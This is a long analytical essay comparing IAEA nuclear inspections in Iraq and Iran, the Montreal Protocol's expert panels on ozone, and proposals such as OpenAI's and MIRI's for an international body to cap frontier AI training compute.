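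Better instruments would not have revealed this, because inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement around 1970, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted to protect commercial secrets and limit the burden on their plants, so the agreement confined routine inspection to specified points in declared facilities. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a secret plant.

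The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and admit inspectors anywhere only in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven it out of Kuwait. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying away magnet equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance the next month. The inspectors needed technical competence to recognise the equipment, but they got close enough to photograph it because Iraq had lost the war.

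From 1993 the agency worked on ways to check whether a government's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including its mines, and gives inspectors access to more places. Each government decides whether to accept it. If one does, the secretariat can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999.

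No measurement can establish that a country has no secret plant. According to the glossary, the secretariat draws the broader conclusion when it has found no indication that "in its judgement" would cause concern. That judgement relies on practical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense, since an analyst has to recognise which odd purchases or buildings are worth asking about. The agency does try to avoid judging a government's intentions, so its analysts map the technical routes by which a state could get enough material for a bomb without asking whether it plans to take them. This makes the results easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves out intent, which is what they most want to know about.

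### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after four years away, under a new Security Council resolution. The American government claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Its main evidence was a set of aluminium tubes that most American intelligence agencies thought were for centrifuges, though experts at the Department of Energy disagreed. It also cited reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger.

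On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that more than 200 inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He said the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, and the documents about uranium sales from Niger were forgeries. In January he had asked for a few more months to finish the work. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later searched the occupied country and found that Iraq had not revived the programme after 1991.

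The inspectors were right, under heavy pressure from the agency's most powerful member, which is the best evidence that their findings do not simply follow the wishes of governments. They could not prevent the war, although their reports made it easier for other governments to refuse to support it, and the United States never obtained a Council resolution expressly authorising the invasion. But ElBaradei could not say whether anyone should trust Saddam Hussein once the inspectors had left, which Washington considered the decisive question.

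### Iran and the vote of June 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump left the agreement in 2018 because he thought its terms were bad. Iran then began to exceed them, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

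A separate dispute concerned old traces of uranium. In 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear equipment at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The tip came from an enemy of Iran, but laboratories could analyse the particles regardless of who had suggested the site.

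On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The sites had belonged to an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or still had it somewhere. In *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the Arms Control Association, an American research group, found clear evidence in Grossi's report that Iran had broken its obligations, but no evidence of a current secret programme.

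The IAEA Board voted on 12 June to adopt its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In it, the Board "notes" the Director General's conclusions about material and sites, then "finds" on its own authority that Iran's failures amount to non-compliance. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. KY Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations* gives the vote as 19 to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against and 11 abstentions. These governments had all received the same report, and they could disagree about what to do without disputing its technical findings.

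Iran called the vote a "political resolution", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025), and announced another enrichment plant. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. Israel had prepared for such an attack for years, so the vote may not have caused it. But any government that watched these events now has more reason to fear a critical report, and perhaps to give inspectors less information.

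### A stockpile nobody can check

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency estimates that a state that had prepared everything else could turn such material into bomb parts within weeks. In November 2026, inspectors had not seen the stock for 17 months.

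Inspectors still do not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran had declared the plant, and they were due to examine it in June 2025 when the war began. Iran has since told them that the plant was attacked. In satellite images, the agency's analysts have seen vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium.

Attempts to restore inspection have repeatedly depended on events outside the agency's control. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspection. Two months later, the Board passed another resolution asking for information about the stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The Russian Federation (2025) had told the Board that Grossi's report contained no request for a resolution. The vote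 may therefore have deprived inspectors of a way to return, although Iran had not yet delivered the account of its bombed sites that it had promised in Cairo.

In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification. Two days after the second, the United States and Israel attacked again. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) suggested that inspections were about to restart. But since the February attack Iran has let inspectors into only one site, the power station at Bushehr.

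Under the agency's founding statute, the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 speech in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany stressed this duty and listed the times the Board had postponed reporting Iran to give it another chance. They called their new resolution "technical and balanced". Iran's ambassador called it a "political tool", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

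The resolution passed on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The breach it reported was well documented, so Iran was wrong to treat it as an invention. But the duty to report is partly political, because governments can put it off for fifteen months while they negotiate and then carry it out when they lose patience. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and new sanctions are unlikely because both countries can veto them.

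Grossi wrote in his report of 13 November that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), on an Iranian news site, correctly points out that an inability to verify is not proof of diversion. It is no evidence of innocence either, and governments have to decide how long they can accept the uncertainty. Grossi proposed gradual steps towards normal inspection. Six days later, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

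Iran replies that it can't reasonably be asked to admit inspectors to places its enemies are bombing. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks. The safety argument has some merit for the ruined enrichment plants, but less for the thirteen declared facilities that were not attacked in June 2025. Inspectors have been unable to visit most of those thirteen since the second war began.

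### Why rivals use the agency

In *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Elisabeth Roehrlich describes how Cold War rivals founded the agency together to spread nuclear technology and to prevent its military use. Combining these aims gave poorer countries a reason to join, even though the two seem contradictory. The agency's reputation as a technical body also let Soviet and American officials work together there while they quarrelled elsewhere, much as David Mitrany had hoped of international agencies.

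On this reading, the agency offers technical credibility. India and Pakistan would be unlikely to let each other's officials into their reactors, but both admit the agency's inspectors to the plants they have placed under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency found all the safeguarded items in India, Pakistan and Israel still in peaceful use. The arguments about Iran also support this reading. Western governments and Russia cite the same reports by the Director General for opposite conclusions, which they could not do if either side thought the figures were invented.

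A realist would reply that the agency succeeds where powerful states want it to, or where it asks little of them. India, Pakistan and Israel all have nuclear weapons, which the agency does not inspect. Iraq opened its secret buildings to inspectors in 1991, when the great powers were united. They were divided in 2003, and the agency's correct finding did not stop the invasion. The United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran even though Iran was complying with it.

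The realist is largely right about enforcement but underrates what the agency can do without it. The Board has ruled against Iran even though two permanent members of the Security Council voted no, and most countries accept inspection without being threatened with force. They benefit because neighbours who can believe their declarations have less reason to build bombs of their own. The inspectors' accuracy matters most to governments that have not decided to get a bomb and want to know whether anyone else has. A similar agency for artificial intelligence would need such governments as well as good inspectors.

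Credibility also limits what Director General Grossi can say. On 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi has said many times that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility. If he condemned the United States and Israel by name, he might get his inspectors into Isfahan, but Washington would be less likely to believe what they reported.

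## How much did expert panels contribute to protecting the ozone layer?

Hardly anyone wanted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for their own sake, whereas nuclear inspectors often deal with governments that want what the treaty forbids. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and as solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985 three British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third.

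The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. This is the best available evidence that experts can settle political questions.

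The treaty created the expert panels, so they did not produce the original bargain, a cut of 50 percent. No scientist had calculated that this was the right amount. The American government had wanted an eventual cut of 95 percent, and the European Community had at first wanted little more than a cap on production.

### Panels that advise and majorities that bind

Governments must review the treaty's controls at least every four years, using assessments from three expert panels. One panel studies the atmosphere, and a second studies the effects of ultraviolet radiation on health, crops and wildlife. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports what could replace each chemical, how soon and at what cost. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, describes how hundreds of scientists contribute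 to the atmospheric assessment. Outside reviewers read the drafts before the authors agree on a summary for governments.

Many members of the technology panel and its committees come from companies that make or use the chemicals. This creates conflicts of interest, but it also brings in what Oakeshott called practical knowledge. In 1987 electronics firms thought they could not clean circuit boards without CFCs, and an atmospheric chemist could not have told a government whether they were right. Engineers on the solvents committee compared methods, and by early 1992 the Canadian firm Northern Telecom had stopped using CFC solvents, partly by changing how it soldered so that the boards no longer needed cleaning.

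Governments can tighten an existing control by adopting an adjustment. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Suppose 100 developing and 50 industrial countries vote, and 80 of the first group and 24 of the second are in favour. The total of 104 is more than two thirds of the votes, but the proposal fails because 24 is less than half of 50. Once adopted, an adjustment binds every member without further ratification, including those that voted against it.

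The expert panels' clearest contribution was to help tighten the cuts agreed in 1987, which alone would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising. In 1989 the technology panel reported that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000. The next year governments agreed to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996. Governments have always reached consensus on such adjustments, though the possibility of a vote gives a reluctant minority a reason to compromise.

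The experts still only gave advice. Each government agreed that a majority of other governments could bind it, but none gave the panels that power. The majority can only tighten controls on chemicals already on the list. To add a new kind of chemical, governments need an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. In 2016 they used the Kigali Amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

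### The state of the ozone layer

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

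The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference mainly to unusual winds around Antarctica. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, and one of the scientists who measured it estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

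Some of the expected delay in the ozone layer's recovery comes from an old assumption. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption rested on the belief that only 0.5 percent of this material escapes. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that feedstock use has risen by 163 percent since 2000 and that the emissions could delay recovery by about seven years. Scientists can correct the 0.5 percent estimate, but governments would have to confront the chemical industry to end the exemption.

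### A community of experts

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas gave much of the credit for the ban to an "epistemic community". He used the term for a network of professionals who have recognised competence in a subject and share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. This one included atmospheric chemists, American officials, and the staff of the United Nations Environment Programme under its director, Mostafa Tolba.

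Haas argued that governments facing an unfamiliar problem turn to people who seem to understand it, and that those people then help draft the policy, with some becoming officials. He found that the American government, where the network of experts had good access, acted earlier than the British and French governments, which listened more to their chemical companies.

The timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs supports him. DuPont was the largest CFC producer, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March, although its commercial position had hardly changed in those three weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

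The political scientist Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the science available in 1987 did not determine a policy. Researchers had not yet established what caused the Antarctic hole, and the negotiators formally left it out of their calculations. People who accepted the same models could favour a freeze, a halving or a ban. In her account, officials who knew how to present the findings mattered more than a consensus among scientists. Haas could count those officials as members of the community, but a community that includes the treaty's negotiators is bound to look influential.

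### Substitutes and the interests of producers

A simpler explanation is that the ban was cheap and DuPont expected to profit from it. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue, and the older ones sold at low prices and could be made by many firms. Substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more. DuPont also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs on its own and leave foreign competitors free to sell them, so from 1986 it supported some international limit.

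The treaty helped to create the substitutes that made compliance easy. DuPont largely stopped researching them around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Companies had little reason to develop a more expensive gas while the cheap one was legal.

The low cost also mattered to governments. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1987 treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion. These totals depend on the value the agency put on deaths far in the future. But even if the benefits of acting alone were only a fiftieth of its estimate, they would be about $27 billion, still more than the cost.

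The United States had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. This is the greatest difference from atomic energy in 1946, when each side feared that it would lose if it gave up the bomb and the other side cheated. But an explanation based on national interests still depends on the experts, because no government would have known it had an interest at stake if chemists had not discovered an invisible danger.

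### Payments and trade limits

Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and were about to buy many more refrigerators. The 1987 treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out and asked who would pay for the new technology. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra cost of switching to that technology. They set the first three-year budget at $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

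An Executive Committee with seven members from each group of countries runs the fund. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the work, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes, or individual donor governments do. By October 2026 the fund had approved plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all members had met their first targets.

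Donors decide how much to give for the next stage, though experts can estimate its cost. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November governments negotiated a budget of $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The previous budget was $965 million.

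The treaty also bans members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members, unless those countries show that they comply anyway. Suppose a country would save *a* by staying out, but would lose *b* if it could trade these chemicals with nobody. If members make up a share *m* of the market, the ban costs it *mb*, so it does better to join once *m* is greater than *a*/*b*. For a country that would save $30 million and could lose $100 million, that threshold is 30 percent. The treaty could take effect only once countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and by then the ban would cost this country about $67 million.

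The payments and trade limits explain universal membership better than Haas's community of experts does. No scientific assessment of the stratosphere would have persuaded India's finance ministry to pay to fix a problem that richer countries had caused.

### Few producers and measurable air

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other companies made most of the rest. Governments could therefore control production at a small number of large plants instead of policing every refrigerator. CFCs also mix into the air, where scientists can measure them without anyone's permission.

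In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. A year later another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Instruments abroad cannot detect Iran's missing uranium in this way.

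Monitoring is harder than this success suggests. The stations happened to be downwind of the factories, and much of the southern hemisphere has no comparable coverage. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Scientists also find more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports account for. In November 2026 governments asked for more analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host new stations.

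### Strawberries and methyl bromide

The panels' hardest test came from farmers who used methyl bromide, a gas that growers inject into soil to kill pests and weeds before planting strawberries or tomatoes. Its bromine destroys ozone. Industrial countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical" uses. A government could nominate a use if growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and would otherwise suffer "significant market disruption". A committee of specialists reviewed each nomination and recommended an amount, and the member governments then decided how much to allow.

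Someone has to decide what the criteria mean, even though they look technical. Suppose a strawberry grower takes in $50,000 a hectare and spends $45,000. If the alternative reduces the harvest by 5 percent, the grower loses $2,500, half the profit. An agronomist can measure the smaller harvest in a field trial, but the trial can't establish whether an alternative that halves the grower's profit is feasible.

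American growers who used methyl bromide, especially in California and Florida, had strong political support. Congress had already postponed the national ban from 2001 to 2005 to match the treaty's deadline. The government then sought exemptions for more than a third of the amount the country had used in 1991. Other governments objected, and the treaty's members failed to agree at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one in March 2004. The United States eventually received exemptions for about 9,550 tonnes in 2005, or 37 percent of its 1991 use.

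The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the American rules allowed new production while companies still held large stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions the treaty's members made after ratification were not law that American judges could enforce. The members' limits on exemptions therefore depended on the American government's willingness to respect them.

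The growers prevailed at first, but the yearly reviews gradually reduced the exemption. For 2008 the United States asked for about 6,400 tonnes and received about 5,400. It had to explain each year what it had done to find alternatives, and its requests shrank as growers adopted other fumigants and methods. Its last exemption, for 2016, was about 235 tonnes. The sociologist Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), saw the episode as governments putting growers' profits ahead of the ozone layer. He was right about the early years, when the growers gained time that the treaty had not promised them, but they lost the exemption after about eleven years.

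They lost partly because the burden of proof was on them. By contrast, the treaty sets no limit on methyl bromide for quarantine, such as fumigating timber and fruit before shipment, and governments need not justify each use to the committee. Quarantine use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. The same specialists have identified alternatives for a good part of it, but their findings have had much less effect.

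### What governments settled first

The panels could settle how fast to phase out a chemical because governments had already agreed to phase it out. A technical report on solvents could change a deadline only once no member still claimed a right to use CFCs indefinitely. Governments also had to settle who would pay and how to treat countries outside the treaty. Without the fund, India could not have afforded the substitutes, even if a report showed that they existed. The negotiators created these conditions through bargaining, though scientists had given them the reason to bargain.

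Politics did not create all the favourable conditions. The gases were detectable because of their chemistry, and the industry happened to be concentrated in a few firms. There was also time to correct mistakes. If a country cheated for five years, the ozone layer would recover slightly later and other countries could find out and respond, whereas they might be unable to stop a country that had secretly built atomic bombs for that long.

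The Soviet Union's conduct shows how much these conditions mattered. In 1946 it refused to let a majority of other states decide its punishment under the atomic plan. In 1987 it bargained for a clause that let it finish the CFC factories in its current five-year plan, and then joined a treaty under which two thirds of the members could tighten the limits without Soviet consent. It still had reason to expect Western countries to outvote it often, but these votes would concern refrigerants rather than atomic energy.

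## What would an international agreement on AI leave to experts?

Under the ozone treaty, expert panels helped governments reach a goal they had already agreed on. Governments have no such goal for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The American and Chinese governments both want to lead in it, and the companies that build it disagree about how dangerous it is. Several groups have nevertheless drafted plans for an international body to control it, and each plan leaves some decisions to that body's experts.

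Most of these plans measure AI by the amount of computing used to train it. To train a model, the program at the core of an AI system, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks to adjust the billions of numbers inside it. Engineers can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations this will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

### Something like the IAEA

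In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the American company OpenAI, proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) compares this agency to the IAEA. The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, while companies could develop lesser systems without licences or audits. Companies could adopt some of its rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law.

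The comparison with the IAEA understates the proposed agency's power. National regulators, not the IAEA's inspectors, decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. Altman and his colleagues wanted their agency to test AI systems against safety standards and restrict their release. Someone would therefore have to set a standard of acceptable risk for its staff to apply.

They wanted the agency to concentrate on threats to humanity's existence and leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. That boundary would be hard to keep, because what an AI is allowed to say can affect the risk of a catastrophe, for instance if it can explain how to make a virus more contagious.

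The three men wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this. They also doubted that anyone could stop the creation of superintelligence. Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, they wrote, "and even that isn't guaranteed to work". Their company was trying to build superintelligence, so they had an obvious interest in this conclusion.

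### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, think governments should try to stop its development. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. It is much more detailed than an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

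The MIRI researchers define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system for that ability, so the researchers propose treating anyone who breaks the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. The consultants of 1946 took the same approach when they made every mine outside the Authority a violation, whatever its owners intended.

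The main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run.

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval, using only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Companies have already trained models with more computation than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Their owners could keep running them but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors all of its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing.

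Limits on chips support the limits on training. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without telling the authorities. They would allow this because 16 H100s at full speed can perform 10²² operations in about a week but would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to move all larger groups of chips to declared sites and register them. Governments would also update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had confirmed its destruction.

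The researchers also want to restrict research into better training methods, because these would let a small training run achieve what once took a large one. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would monitor those people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. AI researchers would probably resent the monitoring as much as the consultants of 1946 expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors.

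Deciding which research to restrict would also take judgement. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, for example, would speed up both weather forecasting and AI training. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars. They recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it as the only way to keep the other limits effective.

### Who may change the limits

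A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under a Director-General, and an Executive Council would supervise it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. They would have to agree on every new measure, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. If delay would threaten security, the Director-General could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

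Washington and Beijing would be delegating power while keeping close control over its use. The arrangement is closer to guardianship for other countries, since the council could invite their governments to join its debates but need not give them a vote. A country could refuse to sign, but it would then lose access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects where power lies and that a small council can act faster. They expect the council might later admit other powerful states.

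The researchers have at least learned from the atomic talks, because their plan, unlike Baruch's, gives both great powers a veto. But the council must approve challenge inspections, which are searches of suspected sites, and it decides by consensus. Unless another clause overrides this, the United States could block a search in Texas and China could block one in Guizhou. The researchers rely partly on each country's intelligence services to find what the other is hiding.

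The physicist Anthony Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give the experts more freedom. Governments would negotiate the first limit with a new agency, which could then lower it when training methods improved. This would suit governments that wanted to bind themselves against later temptation, but they would have to trust the agency's estimate of how fast methods were improving, and such estimates vary greatly.

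### A limit that has to move

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ operations today. Better methods will reduce that number each year. If they reduce it by a factor of *r* each year, the same ability will take 10²⁴ / *rᵗ* operations after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of *r* = 3, and other published estimates are as high as 60.

| | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
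|---|---|---|
| Operations needed today | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Time on 16 H100 chips, after one year | about 8 months | about 12 days |

At the slower rate, the number would fall below 10²² after a little over four years, and a laboratory could then train the dangerous model without reporting it. At the faster rate, this would take about thirteen months.

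The Director-General has to pick a rate. If he assumes threefold and the truth is sixtyfold, his new limit of 3.3 × 10²³ operations will allow runs as powerful as those that took 2 × 10²⁵ a year earlier, twenty times the original limit. If he makes the opposite mistake, he will ban runs with only a twentieth of the power that the governments agreed to allow. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low, because they think one that is too high could be fatal. Someone who considers extinction much less likely could accept every number in the table and still prefer to risk setting the limit too high.

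More research would narrow the range, but the estimates also differ in what they count. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of how well models predict text. Researchers who compare scores on harder tests, and include small models trained on a large model's answers, can get a much higher figure. The relevant figure depends on the danger. Small laboratories could match today's best models by training on their answers, since the treaty would leave those models in use, but nobody could surpass them this way because there would be no better model to learn from.

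The treaty would make the rate of progress harder to measure. If the research restrictions worked, progress would slow by an unknown amount, and anyone still improving the methods illegally would not publish the results. The technical body would learn something about lawful methods from studying the medium-sized models it had approved, but little about secret ones.

Lowering the limit would also change who has an advantage. A company that already owned a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could keep selling access to it, while newcomers would lose the right to train a competing model. A hospital that wanted to train a model on its own scans might need an exemption, which the technical body could grant if the Director-General considered the work safe.

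The effect on the two governments is harder to predict. The American government might welcome a lower limit because it would preserve American models' lead. But the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15 percent, and a lower limit would make that advantage less useful. Whichever government preferred the old limit could restore it by withholding its approval for thirty days.

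If the limit on unregistered chips fell in proportion to the training limit, it would drop from 16 chips to about five after a year in which methods improved threefold. After a year of sixtyfold improvement, it would be about a quarter of one chip, and inspectors would have to start monitoring individual computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor consumers' computers, and this is their main argument for restricting research before methods improve that much.

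They concede that their numbers are guesses and that they would rather limit a model's abilities, if anyone could predict them. They defend fixed numbers as a way to prevent quarrels over vague words, and cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the two sides still had to agree how to measure the size of a test. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit, and many seismologists replied that the American method overstated the size of Soviet tests because the rock there carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada.

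### Chips compared with plutonium

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, since an inspector can count 10,000 of them and read their serial numbers. A few companies make almost all advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Taiwan's position is delicate because China claims the island, but Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspection under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, without belonging to the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

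It is much harder to tell what someone has done with a chip, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model is still in its rack, whereas plutonium that a government has put into a bomb is missing from the store. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. For now they would need constant physical access, which could expose trade secrets and private data. The MIRI researchers hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits.

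Someone could also divide a forbidden run among small sites. One hundred groups of 16 chips, costing about $50 million in total, could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in a week, although slow connections between the sites would delay them. Each group would be legal by itself. The draft treaty forbids linking them to do one job, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

A finished model is also hard to control because a thief can copy it without removing anything. Many developers have already published their models for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot take those back. A country that hands over a model, unlike one that gives up its plutonium, may have kept a copy. Control therefore has to begin before training, when inspectors can still see the chips but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

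### Cheats and outsiders

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and ignored everyone else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their plan therefore also covers states that never sign. Members would refuse to sell them chips and chip-making equipment, then impose sanctions. Finally, members would use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, which could cover anything from a cyberattack to bombing a data centre.

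If one superintelligence could kill everyone, as the MIRI researchers believe, force might be justified. But the members would have to judge from outside whether a foreign project was on course to build one. The American claims about Iraq in 2003 are a reason to have independent inspectors weigh such evidence, but those inspectors might have no access to a country that had never signed.

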